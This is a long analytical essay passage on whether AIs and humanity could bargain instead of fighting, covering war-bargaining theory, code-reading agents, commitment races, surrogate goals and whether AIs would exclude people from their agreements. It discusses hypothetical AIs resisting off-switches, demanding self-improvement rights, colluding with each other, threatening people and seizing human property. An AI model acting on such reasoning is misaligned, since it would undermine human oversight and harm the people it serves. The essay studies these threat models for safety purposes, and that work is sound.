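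Private information can lead the parties to disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its own chance at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from war, so it demands at least 0.7. B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it will leave A no more than 0.5, and no split satisfies both. In general, a deal is possible only if the gap between the two estimates is smaller than the combined losses from fighting. Here the gap is 0.4 and the combined losses are 0.2. If each side instead lost 0.25 by fighting, A would settle for 0.55 and B would concede up to 0.65, so they could agree on a split despite their different estimates.

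Fearon argues that each side has a reason to mislead the other, even though they could in principle share information until their estimates matched. A state that successfully exaggerates its strength gets a better deal, so its rival discounts what it says, and a state that tells the truth has no easy way to prove it. Providing proof can also weaken the state, since a secret weapon may be less useful once the enemy has seen it.

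In a commitment problem, both sides prefer some deal to war, but at least one would later have a reason to break it, and no authority can enforce the deal. Fearon uses this to explain wars against a rising power, wars in which each side fears that the other will strike first, and some wars over strategic territory. For example, a hill that overlooks the enemy's cities is hard to bargain over because whoever gets it can then demand more.

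Fearon found indivisible stakes the least convincing of the three explanations. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and only one could take it. But rivals can usually pay each other, link the dispute to other issues, take turns or draw lots. Fearon notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

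A lottery only helps if the loser honours it. Suppose A and B replace their war with a lottery that gives A everything with a probability of 0.6. If A loses, it can still attack, with an expected payoff of 0.5. A's total chance of taking everything would then be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, so B has little reason to take part. Lotteries suit AIs with all-or-nothing goals, but they therefore need especially reliable enforcement. By contrast, if the two sides agree to a split inside the bargaining range, neither gains by attacking afterwards unless the balance of power changes.

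### Why people and AIs might fail to settle

Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that information failures and commitment problems are unusually likely between people and AIs. He limits the argument to AIs that are about as powerful as humanity. A vastly stronger AI would lose so little by fighting that the bargaining model would be uninformative, as it is about people who step on anthills.

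People and AIs would find it hard to estimate their odds of winning a war against each other. An AI's scores on multiple-choice tests don't translate into a chance of victory. The war might be fought over information and computer networks, with no earlier wars of the same kind to learn from. Biological weapons might have no effect on the AIs. Even an AI's developers have little insight into how it would pursue its goals in a new situation.

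Uncertainty alone would not prevent a deal, because both sides could be uncertain in the same way. Goldstein adds reasons to expect their estimates to differ. People and AIs may analyse the same evidence by different methods. Some human leaders may refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent, and so put their own chance of victory near 100%. Bluffing also works better when neither side knows what the other can do.

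The commitment problems are at least as serious. AIs will probably keep getting stronger, so people would have reason to doubt that a later, more powerful AI would honour today's terms. The two sides would also bargain over some things that are sources of power, as strategic territory is in Fearon's account. For example, an AI would lose power by accepting an off-switch and gain it by winning the right to improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right to it would shift the balance of power.

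He also expects such a war to be hard to limit. In his model, each side chooses between limited and total war. If both limit the war, each gets 0.4, and if both wage total war, each gets 0.1. If only one limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. On these figures, a side does better by limiting the war only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will do the same. Human enemies have often gained that confidence from boundaries that both sides recognise, such as a coastline, the distinction between soldiers and civilians, or the taboo on nuclear weapons. AIs may have no civilians or cities of their own for the other side to spare in return, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

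Two AIs bargaining would share some of these difficulties. Their abilities could change just as quickly, and they would have no earlier wars between AIs to learn from. But if both run in data centres, depend on chips and electricity, and reason in similar ways, they would have more in common with each other than with people. Goldstein's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that AIs and people would keep the peace than to doubt that AIs would keep it among themselves.

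Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of what AIs can do, limits on how fast they improve, and trade that gives both sides more to lose. He also suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that a conflict could stop at a border. To keep AIs from uniting against people, he proposes building them with many different architectures, which would make it hard for them to coordinate. That diversity could also keep them from reaching the compromises that the hopeful argument depends on.

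### Agents that can read each other's code

Software agents might be able to show each other how they will decide, which people cannot do. Open-source game theory studies agents that read each other's programs before they act. Its usual test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so two players who care only about their own points both defect and get 1 each instead of 2.

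In a variant of this game, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses whether to cooperate or defect. One simple program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and get 2. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of arrangement a program equilibrium in 2004. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines it as a set of programs where no player can do better by changing its own program while the others keep theirs.

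The identical-code program lets each player verify that the other will cooperate, but it is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player adds a harmless comment to its copy, the two programs defect against each other. Two AIs from different companies would never have identical code.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a sturdier program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to a certain length for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it as long as its proof system never proves anything false.

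When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This seems circular, because what each can prove about the other depends on what the other can prove about it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this. It says that if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is "both copies cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can establish this from the code, so it can also prove that both copies cooperate. If the copies search for long enough, they find that proof and cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have written out the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

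These results show that agents can make trustworthy promises without a court or an army to enforce them. Predicting what such agents will do is harder. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) describes designs that look as if they would defect against each other but cooperate, and others that do the reverse. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's code, analysing an opponent's code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

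Real AIs are also harder to read than these short programs. A neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and reading them doesn't reveal its plans in the way that reading DupocBot's code does. A rival might only be able to ask it questions, or might know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues model such cases by giving each program an uncertain belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation, and more of that cooperation survived when successful programs spread at the expense of others. So partial transparency can help AIs cooperate even when they can't prove what their opponents will do.

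Two AIs that can't fully understand each other's workings might keep an agreement by handing control of the disputed assets to a short program that both can read. The program would carry out the agreement, much as a smart contract on a blockchain makes a payment once certain conditions are met. The AIs would still have to verify that the program they inspected is the one that runs, and that neither side has kept weapons outside the program's control.

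### Building a successor together

A values handshake would go further, with two AIs jointly building a successor that pursues a compromise between their values. Each could check the successor as they build it, instead of trusting the other's account of its own code. They could also transfer their assets to it in small steps, so that neither gains much by stopping halfway. Either AI could still hide some of its assets, which would remain a problem.

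A jointly built machine could also help when two sides disagree about their odds of winning a war. In the earlier example, A put its chance of winning at 0.8 while B put A's chance at 0.4, and no fixed split satisfied both. They could build a machine that examines both sides' secrets, works out the true odds without revealing anything else, and divides the territory in proportion to them. A would expect a share of 0.8 and B a share of 0.6, while they expect only 0.7 and 0.5 from war. Both would therefore prefer the deal to fighting, although at least one of them will be disappointed by the result. The deal requires both sides to trust the machine's estimate and prevents either from backing out if disappointed.

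Critch studied what a shared machine should do when its makers disagree about the world even after learning each other's views. As the cake example showed, such parties can both gain from a bet. To capture all such gains, the machine must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It must also multiply the weight it gives to each party's goals by the probability that party assigned to what the machine has since observed.

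Suppose two AIs start with equal weights in a shared successor, which sends a probe to look for metal on a distant planet. The first AI gave an 80% chance to finding metal, and the second gave it 40%. If the probe finds metal, their weights become

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2,

so the first AI now has two thirds of the total and the second has one third. If the same thing happens on a second planet, the first AI's share rises to 80%. If the first probe had found nothing, the second AI would have had three quarters. Each AI accepts the arrangement because it expects its own predictions to do better.

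In the cake example, the same rule changes the weights from equal to 0.9 and 0.1 once the robot sees a red tint, so it gives Alice the whole cake. Critch shows that no robot with fixed weights could carry out that deal. When the parties share the same beliefs, their weights never change.

The shift in weights makes enforcement more important. After the first planet, the second AI would prefer its old weight back, so the successor must be able to resist that AI. Critch also warns that each party has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do without a deal when negotiating the starting weights.

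### Many fair deals and no neutral way to choose

Even if two AIs can inspect each other and make binding promises, they still have to choose one deal from the many that would be better than war, and each prefers a different one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that greater intelligence doesn't remove this problem. The American and Soviet governments both considered nuclear war a catastrophe, yet they came close to it during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The essay claims that superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have guaranteed a better result.

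Even AIs that can read each other's code can still fail to agree. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants must schedule a meeting for their owners. One owner values the first slot at 3 and the second at 1, and the other owner values them the other way round. Both value a third slot at 1. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0.

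Each assistant could submit a stubborn program, which always names its owner's favourite slot, or a flexible one, which names that slot but gives way on reading that the other program is stubborn. Suppose each assistant believes that the other will submit one of these two programs. Being stubborn gives its owner 3 if the other is flexible and 0 if it isn't, while accepting the other's favourite slot gives 1 for sure. An assistant therefore does best to be stubborn if it thinks the chance that the other is flexible is more than one third. If both reason this way, both submit stubborn programs and nobody meets, even though each program can read the other perfectly, because neither can change once submitted.

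The parties may also follow different rules for what counts as a fair deal. In the resource-division example with no payoff from conflict, Nash's rule gave people 30% of the resources, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gave them 26%. An AI that will never offer people more than 26% can't reach a deal with a negotiator that will never accept less than 30%, so even this small difference could leave both sides with nothing.

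A party might refuse a slightly unfair offer to avoid being exploited, even when war would be much worse. If an AI accepts anything better than war, others have a reason to offer it terms only barely better than war. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AIs could acquire a tendency to refuse unfair offers from competition during training, from imitating people, or from deliberate choices by their developers.

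People differ in what they consider fair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. The centre's essay cites a study of fifteen small-scale societies in which average offers ranged from 25% to 57% of the money, while those of Western university students usually fell between 42% and 48%. Other studies found that people cooperate less with members of other cultures. The essay treats this as weak evidence, since the participants may have distrusted strangers.

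An AI can discourage unfair offers without refusing all of them. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The first considers an even split fair, but the second offers it only 40. If the first accepts such offers 80% of the time, the second can expect 0.8 × 60 = 48 from making one, which is less than the 50 it would get by offering an even split. The second AI therefore gains nothing by making a low offer strategically, and the two still usually reach a deal if it sincerely considers 40 fair. The method works best when the AIs have similar ideas of fairness. If the second AI offered only 10, the first would have to refuse almost half the time.

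The AIs could also discuss which rule to adopt, but each rule favours one of them. Choosing a rule is therefore another bargaining problem, and so is choosing a procedure for picking the rule. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes these as "incompatibility problems all the way down". The AIs' beliefs may be incompatible too. One AI may think its threat is believable while the other takes it for a bluff, and evidence may not settle the question in time.

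### The race to commit first

An AI that can make binding commitments can also commit to an unreasonable demand. Suppose one AI rewrites itself so that it can never accept less than two thirds of the resources. A rival that finds this out does best to accept the remaining third, as long as it prefers that to war. Each AI would therefore like to commit first. Each may even avoid learning whether the other has committed, since knowing would put it under pressure to give in. If both commit to demanding two thirds, they cannot reach an agreement.

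The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The "Commitment Races" problem* warns that agents who care only about consequences may want to commit as soon as possible, and that commitments made too early can end in disaster. The worry applies especially to AIs that can modify themselves, since they may be able to keep commitments that no person could.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that a superintelligence would not have to rush its decisions. An agent has only two deadlines, according to the essay, and neither forces a rash decision. It must decide before it reads and verifies another agent's commitment, usually by simulating that agent, and before it uses so much computing power on its decision that others can no longer simulate it. The essay adds that in thought experiments, the agents that win by committing early are often so simple that they resemble rocks,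 which can't respond to anything and so give others no reason to hurry.

This reply is persuasive for two superintelligences that understand the problem before either has committed to anything. It is less persuasive for AIs that learned their bargaining habits in training, or whose developers gave them a tough policy to impress a competitor. A waiting period could help in those cases. If every commitment stayed reversible for a fixed time after it was announced, two AIs with incompatible demands could both withdraw them. They would have to agree to the waiting period early enough, and they would still need to decide who should back down and by how much.

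### Threats, and how to make them less harmful

A party can also improve its position by making failure worse for the other side. Suppose people and an AI are dividing resources, both value every unit equally, and both get 0 without a deal. Nash's rule gives each of them half. Now suppose the AI can credibly threaten, at no cost to itself, to make the failure of the talks so bad for people that their utility would be −0.5. If people get a share *x*, the product of the gains becomes

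(*x* + 0.5)(1 − *x*),

which is largest when *x* is 0.25. The threat halves the human share even if the AI never carries it out.

Threatening to harm people gives leverage over an AI that cares about them, but not over one that cares only about paperclips. Representing human values in the bargain could therefore give other parties a reason to threaten what people value most. If a party carried out such a threat, people could end up worse off than if nobody had cared about them.

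Surrogate goals are a proposal for making failed threats harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a business owner, Bob, whose AI makes decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob can give his AI the extra goal of preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money, and make it care about this exactly as much as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. She is just as likely to get her way as before, and the threat costs her the same. But if the AI refuses and she carries out her threat, Bob loses nothing.

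Alice must believe that the AI responds equally to both threats, but if it does, she has no particular reason to choose the harmless one. Bob could make his AI slightly less willing to give in to threats of advertisements, but this could backfire against someone who ignores the surrogate goal. A surrogate goal also doesn't stop successful extortion. In the resource example, it could protect people from the −0.5 outcome if the talks failed, but the AI could still use the threat to take three quarters of the resources.

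Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt such a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in to both equally often. Extra training and a three-step method both worked well, while simply instructing the model worked poorly. In the three-step method, the model first decides whether the threat is to burn money. If so, it translates the threat into the corresponding ordinary one, then responds to the translation as if it were the original. The last step never mentions the surrogate goal, so the model can't refuse more often on the grounds that burning money is harmless.

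The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. When money was at risk of burning but nobody was making a threat, it changed the model's choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models. The experiment used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old, so its figures are weak evidence of how well current systems would do. It also didn't show whether other agents would switch to the harmless threat. The models could only give in or refuse, but in a real conflict Bob might respond to an attack by running advertisements of his own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

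Surrogate goals belong to a wider class called safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how the parties bargain that never leave anyone worse off than their original strategies would have, and sometimes leave someone better off. One example is replacing a war with a lottery that gives each side the same odds of winning as it had in the war.

DiGiovanni and colleagues build this idea into programs that can renegotiate. Each program first works out what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they keep to their original plans. In the scheduling example, two stubborn assistants could agree to take the third slot whenever they would otherwise name different ones. Each can still win its favourite slot from a flexible opponent, but a clash now gives each owner 1 instead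 of 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a party has no reason to refuse to renegotiate for fear of looking weak. The main assumption is that nobody punishes a program merely for being willing to renegotiate. Each party can then safely accept improvements at least up to the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example that payoff is 1, because the worst efficient result for each owner is a meeting in the other's favourite slot.

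The guarantee is weaker when the parties are dividing resources. Giving everything to one side is efficient, so the other side's lowest efficient payoff, which is all the theorem guarantees it, is zero. The parties may still agree on a better improvement, but they have to choose among many, and each will prefer a different one. The proof also assumes that the programs can read each other exactly and recognise that both can renegotiate. A safe Pareto improvement is safe only for the parties whose strategies it changes, so two AIs could adopt one that benefits both of them and leaves people with nothing.

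### Can developers leave these problems to the AIs?

One argument for leaving bargaining to the AIs is that later systems will understand it much better than people do now. Advanced AIs might search together for a fair rule and settle on one that each finds reasonable enough. AIs with similar training may already share most of their ideas about fairness. Developers who intervene too early could do damage by building in a policy that a wiser system would have rejected.

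The Center on Long-Term Risk is more worried about the bargaining behaviour that training will already have fixed by then. An AI might have learned to insist on a particular kind of deal, and making it smarter might only make it better at pursuing that deal. Even AIs trained in similar ways can end up with incompatible bargaining rules because of random differences at the start of training. The Center concedes that AIs might reason their way to an agreement, but doubts that their training will reliably favour that kind of reasoning.

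It also argues that developers have an advantage over superintelligences in reaching agreement because they know less. Two superintelligences may each know which bargaining rule would give them more, so each has a reason to hold out for that rule. Developers today can't tell which of them a given rule would favour, but they can all see that a war between their systems would be terrible, so it is easier for them to accept any workable rule. Human caution about large losses may help too.

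They could use this advantage to build a single system together, which would remove the need for their AIs to bargain. They could instead build separate but compatible systems, for example by training them to follow the same procedure in high-stakes negotiations. The centre thinks a joint system would be safer but expects many developers to prefer compatibility because it is easier to arrange. It knew of no case in which rivals had merged their projects mainly to solve such a coordination problem, whereas agreements on common standards are familiar.

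Either plan could fail in a close race, because each developer may settle its system's bargaining behaviour before seeing what the others have done. If one developer is clearly ahead, the others can adapt to its choices. But several AIs of comparable power are most likely to emerge from a close race, so the first premise tends to be true when developers find it hardest to coordinate.

The two positions can sensibly be combined. Developers don't need to decide how AIs should divide the universe, and they would probably choose badly. But they can test their systems against those of other companies before release, look for refusals that would turn a small disagreement into a damaging one, and avoid training in commitments the systems can't later revise. A developer who trains an AI to reject every offer it considers unfair has already partly decided how the universe would be divided, perhaps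 without noticing.

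## Would people be included in the agreement?

The fourth premise is that human values significantly influence whatever the AIs agree on. This was assumed in the resource-division example, where people were one of the two bargainers. Bargaining theory predicts what the parties to a negotiation will agree on, but not who the parties will be.

Human interests could enter the agreement in three ways. People could be parties themselves, able to negotiate, refuse, and hold the others to the terms. An AI could represent people and bargain for what they tell it they want, as a lawyer does for a client. Or some of the AIs could themselves care about people, so that a deal that harmed people would be worse for those AIs too. Most of the debate is about people as parties, but the other two ways might still work if that one doesn't.

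### The case for exclusion

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* together, take up the question in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of the book's online supplement. They are not sure that several AIs of similar strength will ever exist. But they argue that even a society of AIs with its own property law would not protect people. Their argument has four premises:

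1. An AI that doesn't care about people has a reason to respect their property only if they can fight back, if they have something worth trading for, or if other AIs would stop dealing with a thief.
2. People could not put up much of a fight against superhuman AIs and would have little to offer them.
3. AIs would go on dealing with an AI that stole only from people.
4. People could not take part in the agreements by which AIs make themselves trustworthy to each other.

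If all four are true, AIs could be scrupulous about each other's property and still take ours.

The third premise is the most disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares support it by arguing that nobody who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn concludes that he is a thief. They add that AIs may not have to judge each other by past conduct, since they might inspect each other's minds or jointly build a successor. An AI that can check directly whether another would rob it doesn't need to infer this from how the other treats people.

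Yudkowsky and Soares support the fourth premise by arguing that people lack a skill needed to help design a jointly trusted AI. They think it extremely unlikely that humans could tell an honest design from one that will cheat them. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which the mice make by running across a board with the options written on it. Nobody could predict when the human residents would take over, but it is easy to predict that the arrangement wouldn't last.

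Mice, however, can't understand a contract or notice that someone has broken one. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher on AI risk, makes a similar point about the common remark that people don't trade with ants. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, which is probably cheaper than a human cleaner. People don't hire ants because there is no way to tell them what the job is or what they would get for it. AIs can talk to people, so that obstacle disappears. Grace concedes that ants can do many things people can't, while AIs may eventually do everything people can. Her argument therefore weakens the animal analogies, but it doesn't show that people would still have anything to sell.

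Some writers on AI risk think that exclusion requires neither mind-reading nor any special skill at designing successors. They expect it to follow from a difference in how well the parties can talk to each other:

1. The terms of a deal take shape over many rounds of talks, and each round gives those present a chance to protect their interests.
2. AIs would communicate with each other much faster and more precisely than with people.
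3. So the AIs would hold many rounds among themselves for each round that included people.
4. The final terms would therefore favour the AIs, even if they disliked each other more than they disliked people.

They illustrate this with a tribe whose land two rival industrial nations want to colonise. The tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. That nation is tempted, but it meets its rival many times before it next meets the tribe. It hints at the offer to gain an advantage in another dispute, and the rival guesses the rest and makes a better offer at the tribe's expense.

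A simple game shows why speed matters. Two AIs and humanity must divide 100 units, and any two can impose a division on the third. The AIs agree to take 50 each. People can break up this deal by offering the first AI 60 and keeping 40, the second AI can then offer the first 70, and so on. Whoever is left out can always offer one of the others more, so the payoffs alone don't exclude anyone. But if the AIs can exchange a thousand offers while people draft one, the AIs can end the bidding when it suits them.

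This game assumes that people are useful allies. If an AI gained nothing from their help, it wouldn't bid for it, no matter how quickly they could communicate. Slow communication is therefore most harmful while people still have something to bargain with, and at that stage they could also have a fast AI of their own negotiate for them.

### The case for shared law

Those who expect people to be included in the agreement usually expect AIs to develop within institutions that already include people, and to find those institutions too useful to abandon. They don't usually imagine people negotiating each term with superintelligences.

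*Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future*, treats civilisation as a kind of superintelligence that combines the knowledge of millions of specialists who make requests of one another, increasingly through voluntary cooperation. Foresight would rather extend this framework to AIs than replace it with one perfect AI. If each AI is a small player among many with different goals, it benefits from a system that lets it call on the others' abilities, so it has a reason to defend that system.

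The book's main precedent is the US Constitution. Its framers gave each official as little power as the job required and set institutions against one another, rather than trying to find rulers with ideal values. They accepted delay in return for protection from tyranny. Foresight hopes that AIs with conflicting goals would restrain each other in the same way, and it thinks a balance among many parties would only have to last until wiser minds could improve on it.

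The economist Robin Hanson made an earlier version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He asked readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire to. They would hardly care how its citizens answer surveys about values, but they would want to know that nobody would rob them. People living among vastly more capable robots would be in a similar position. Hanson thought that if the robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people's "retirement income" could buy a comfortable place in a very rich world.

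Yudkowsky and Soares expect that Hanson's "if" will not hold. In a later post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson suggested how to make that condition more likely to hold. He argued that people and robots should live intermingled, so that many alliances of shared interest include both, and that the institutions that settle disputes should make as few formal distinctions between them as possible. The court that AIs use every day to enforce contracts with each other would then also hear human complaints.

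### Would an AI fear being next?

Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI developers, gives a reason for AIs to keep such a system going. In *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, he proposes letting AIs earn wages and own property. He points out that the other 49 states could amend the Constitution, take all the property in Alaska, worth roughly $1 trillion, and win any war that followed. He thinks they refrain mainly because the seizure would make everyone else wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing.

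Assadi's main historical evidence is the Bolsheviks' attempt to confiscate land and factories between 1918 and 1921. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse the confiscations caused.

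Filan objected that AIs could rob only those who no longer produce anything, so an AI with a job would be safe. Assadi replied that newer models will eventually make each AI obsolete. It will then have savings but no work, as people already will, so a rule that takes property from the unproductive threatens every AI that expects successors.

How much protection this gives depends on what people own. Suppose an AI owns 100 units and its share of all human property would be 10. If it joins in the theft it has 110, but the precedent creates a probability *q* that stronger AIs will later take everything it has. It does better to leave people alone if

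110 × (1 − *q*) < 100,

which is true when *q* is above about 9%. Now suppose people still own most of the world, so that the AI's share of the loot would be 900. It would then have to put *q* above 90% before it held back. The fear of being next therefore protects a modest human holding much better than it protects ownership of nearly everything, which is the case Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind when they doubt that AIs would defer to human title. The calculation leaves out the cost of fighting and the fall in investment, and both would favour restraint.

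The value of *q* depends in turn on whether AIs see people as a separate category. Before the Civil War, American law protected white citizens' property while treating millions of Black people as property, and white owners did not conclude that they would be next. Filan raised the more remote case of pigs, arguing that if fear of setting a precedent restrained the strong, people would spare pigs in the hope that AIs would later spare people. Assadi answered that pigs don't follow any rule against killing that people could join, and that most people have never expected to have stronger successors, whereas AIs will know that they do. But Filan's impression was that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, even though they have thought about such successors for years.

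Assadi's better reply is that the main division need not be between AIs and people. If many kinds of AI with uneven abilities spend decades working in firms alongside people, alliances would include both. He compares Amazon with a man who sells ice cream on a beach. The company is far better at organising people and money, yet it doesn't take his cart, because both belong to the same legal order. Denying AIs rights would sharpen the division between AIs and people, and Assadi notes that slave revolts have sometimes ended in indiscriminate massacres of free people.

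Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein make a related proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They argue that under present law, people and AIs are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best to disable the other permanently. They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, so that the two sides could instead build up a long series of small, mutually beneficial trades. Assadi says that their proposal assumes AIs will want to buy human labour and that his own does not.

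In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares people's future position to that of American pensioners. High earners pay about a fifth of their income to old people, most of them strangers, because emigrating or becoming an outlaw would be worse. The comparison is too optimistic, since pensioners can vote. A commenter on the essay similarly objected that groups have rarely kept political power after losing all their economic power.

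Even if almost every AI respected human property, a few exceptions could start a collapse. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of seizing something from people, and that after one seizure the others had less reason to hold back. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance of at least one seizure would be about 63%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, and suggested that AIs might police each other to protect the system. Human governments routinely police theft when the victims belong to the community they protect.

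### A precarious middle

Peter McCluskey expects the truth to lie somewhere between Foresight's optimism and Yudkowsky's view that AIs would cooperate with each other but not with people. He can't tell which view is closer to the truth, and finds that uncertainty fairly scary. He wrote this in *Cooperation with and between AGIs*, a 2022 post on his blog Bayesian Investor that mostly responds to *Gaming the Future*.

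McCluskey agrees with Foresight that institutions for voluntary cooperation are valuable, but he doubts that the constitutional precedent applies to AIs. Checks and balances work because politicians have a limited ability to collude, and AIs will probably have better tools for cooperating with each other than with people. They might exchange internal representations directly instead of reducing a concept to a word, or take seconds to settle negotiations that people would not think worth starting. AIs could then cooperate voluntarily with each other while acting toward people like a government that nobody could check.

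McCluskey looks for parallels in cooperation between unequal groups. The Amish negotiate lower medical fees because hospitals can rely on them not to sue, since a member who starts a lawsuit has to leave the community. So a small group can get good terms by making a promise that larger groups can't. But the Amish have given up professional leaders and large organisations, which makes it hard to influence the society around them. They thrive in North America today but could not sustain their culture in Europe, and McCluskey calls their situation fairly tenuous. A kindergarten class that wants more cookies is worse off, because teachers can draw on a century of experience with children and the class breaks up after a year.

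McCluskey also questions whether a rule of voluntary interaction has a clear meaning. Every AI gives off waste heat, and if there were enough AIs to warm the Earth, it is unclear whether each one would be imposing something on people without their consent. A legal order that included people would have to answer such questions, and AIs might be better than people at arguing for complicated exceptions.

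McCluskey thinks it very possible that people will have enough negotiating power to get some of their values into the goal the AIs come to share. He also expects AIs at roughly human level to be poor at merging their goals, which would leave some time, though he isn't sure what it would be good for. He concludes that a balance among AIs would "at best leave humans in a precarious position". He would add measures proposed by the engineer Eric Drexler, such as giving AIs limited, specialised goals and having varied systems criticise each other's answers. He thinks such measures have a 50% chance of providing enough time to find something more stable.

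### What colonial history can show

Both sides appeal to the history of empires. Filan mentions that AI-risk writers, notably Daniel Kokotajlo, sometimes argue that societies with better technology have killed weaker ones and taken their possessions. Others add that European powers divided Africa among themselves even though they constantly fought each other. The usual reply is that the colonisers were competitors, and that native peoples did better or worse depending on which colonisers they chose as allies.

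The partition of Africa gives some support to both. *Endogenous Colonial Borders* (Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet, 2025) found evidence against the common belief that Europeans drew the continent's borders arbitrarily. Europeans knew very little about most of Africa in the mid-1880s. To claim territory, they negotiated with African rulers, both to obtain treaties and to learn where the old frontiers ran, which gave Africans some influence over the new borders. The paper found that colonisers rarely split up areas with established states, because rival Europeans could use those states' limits to agree on who got what. *African Borders*, a summary by the same researchers for the African Economic History Network, notes that even some straight borders in the Sahara follow the homelands of different Tuareg groups.

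So African rulers took part in the negotiations, but they mostly influenced where one colony ended and the next began, and had much less say in whether Europeans would rule at all. AIs that divided the world among themselves might likewise find it convenient to follow existing national borders and land registers. The result would look as if it respected human institutions, even though people could have lost control of what happened within those boundaries.

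North America shows more clearly how rivalry can help a weaker party. *From Borderlands to Borders* (Adelman and Aron, 1999) uses "borderlands" to mean contested zones between colonial domains. Native peoples there could play one power against another, at some risk, and they tried to keep the zones open. Around the Great Lakes they could deal with both France and Britain until France gave up its claims there in 1763, and later with both Britain and the United States until those two made a lasting peace after the War of 1812. Once the powers settled their borders, native peoples had far less room to bargain.

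The North American case counts against the hopeful argument as a whole, because the argument's second premise is that AIs make peace with each other and keep it. In North America, peace among the strong removed much of the weaker side's bargaining power. People who rely on rivalry among AIs for their safety should not hope that the AIs will soon settle their differences, unless people are already part of the settlement.

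Assadi argues that conquerors have seldom taken everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. He told Filan about a Mongol plan to kill the population of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, which the adviser Yelü Chucai defeated by pointing out that living farmers could pay tax. The story explains why conquerors so often stopped short of taking everything, but this reason for restraint applies only while the conquered are productive. The hardest question about people and AIs is what happens when people are no longer productive.

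The expropriation of the Cherokees is a closer test of Assadi's theory. Under Thomas Jefferson's policy, many Cherokees adopted modern farming, which needed less land, and the United States made treaties with them. Andrew Jackson's government then broke the treaties and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi considers this irrational even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises and later wars became costlier. But white settlers did not doubt the title to their own farms, so the loss of trust was largely limited to the tribes, as the example of the hen would predict.

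Assadi notes an exception in Tasmania, where British colonists in the nineteenth century destroyed a society that had been isolated for about 12,000 years. He infers from the contrast with other conquests that people are in most danger if a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs appears suddenly, and in less danger if many kinds of AI gradually join human organisations.

These cases don't give a probability that people would be included. Colonised peoples could work, fight and learn to use the newcomers' weapons, and people may be able to do much less of this with superhuman AIs. But people can design the AIs and write the laws under which they are introduced, which no colonised people could do with its colonisers.

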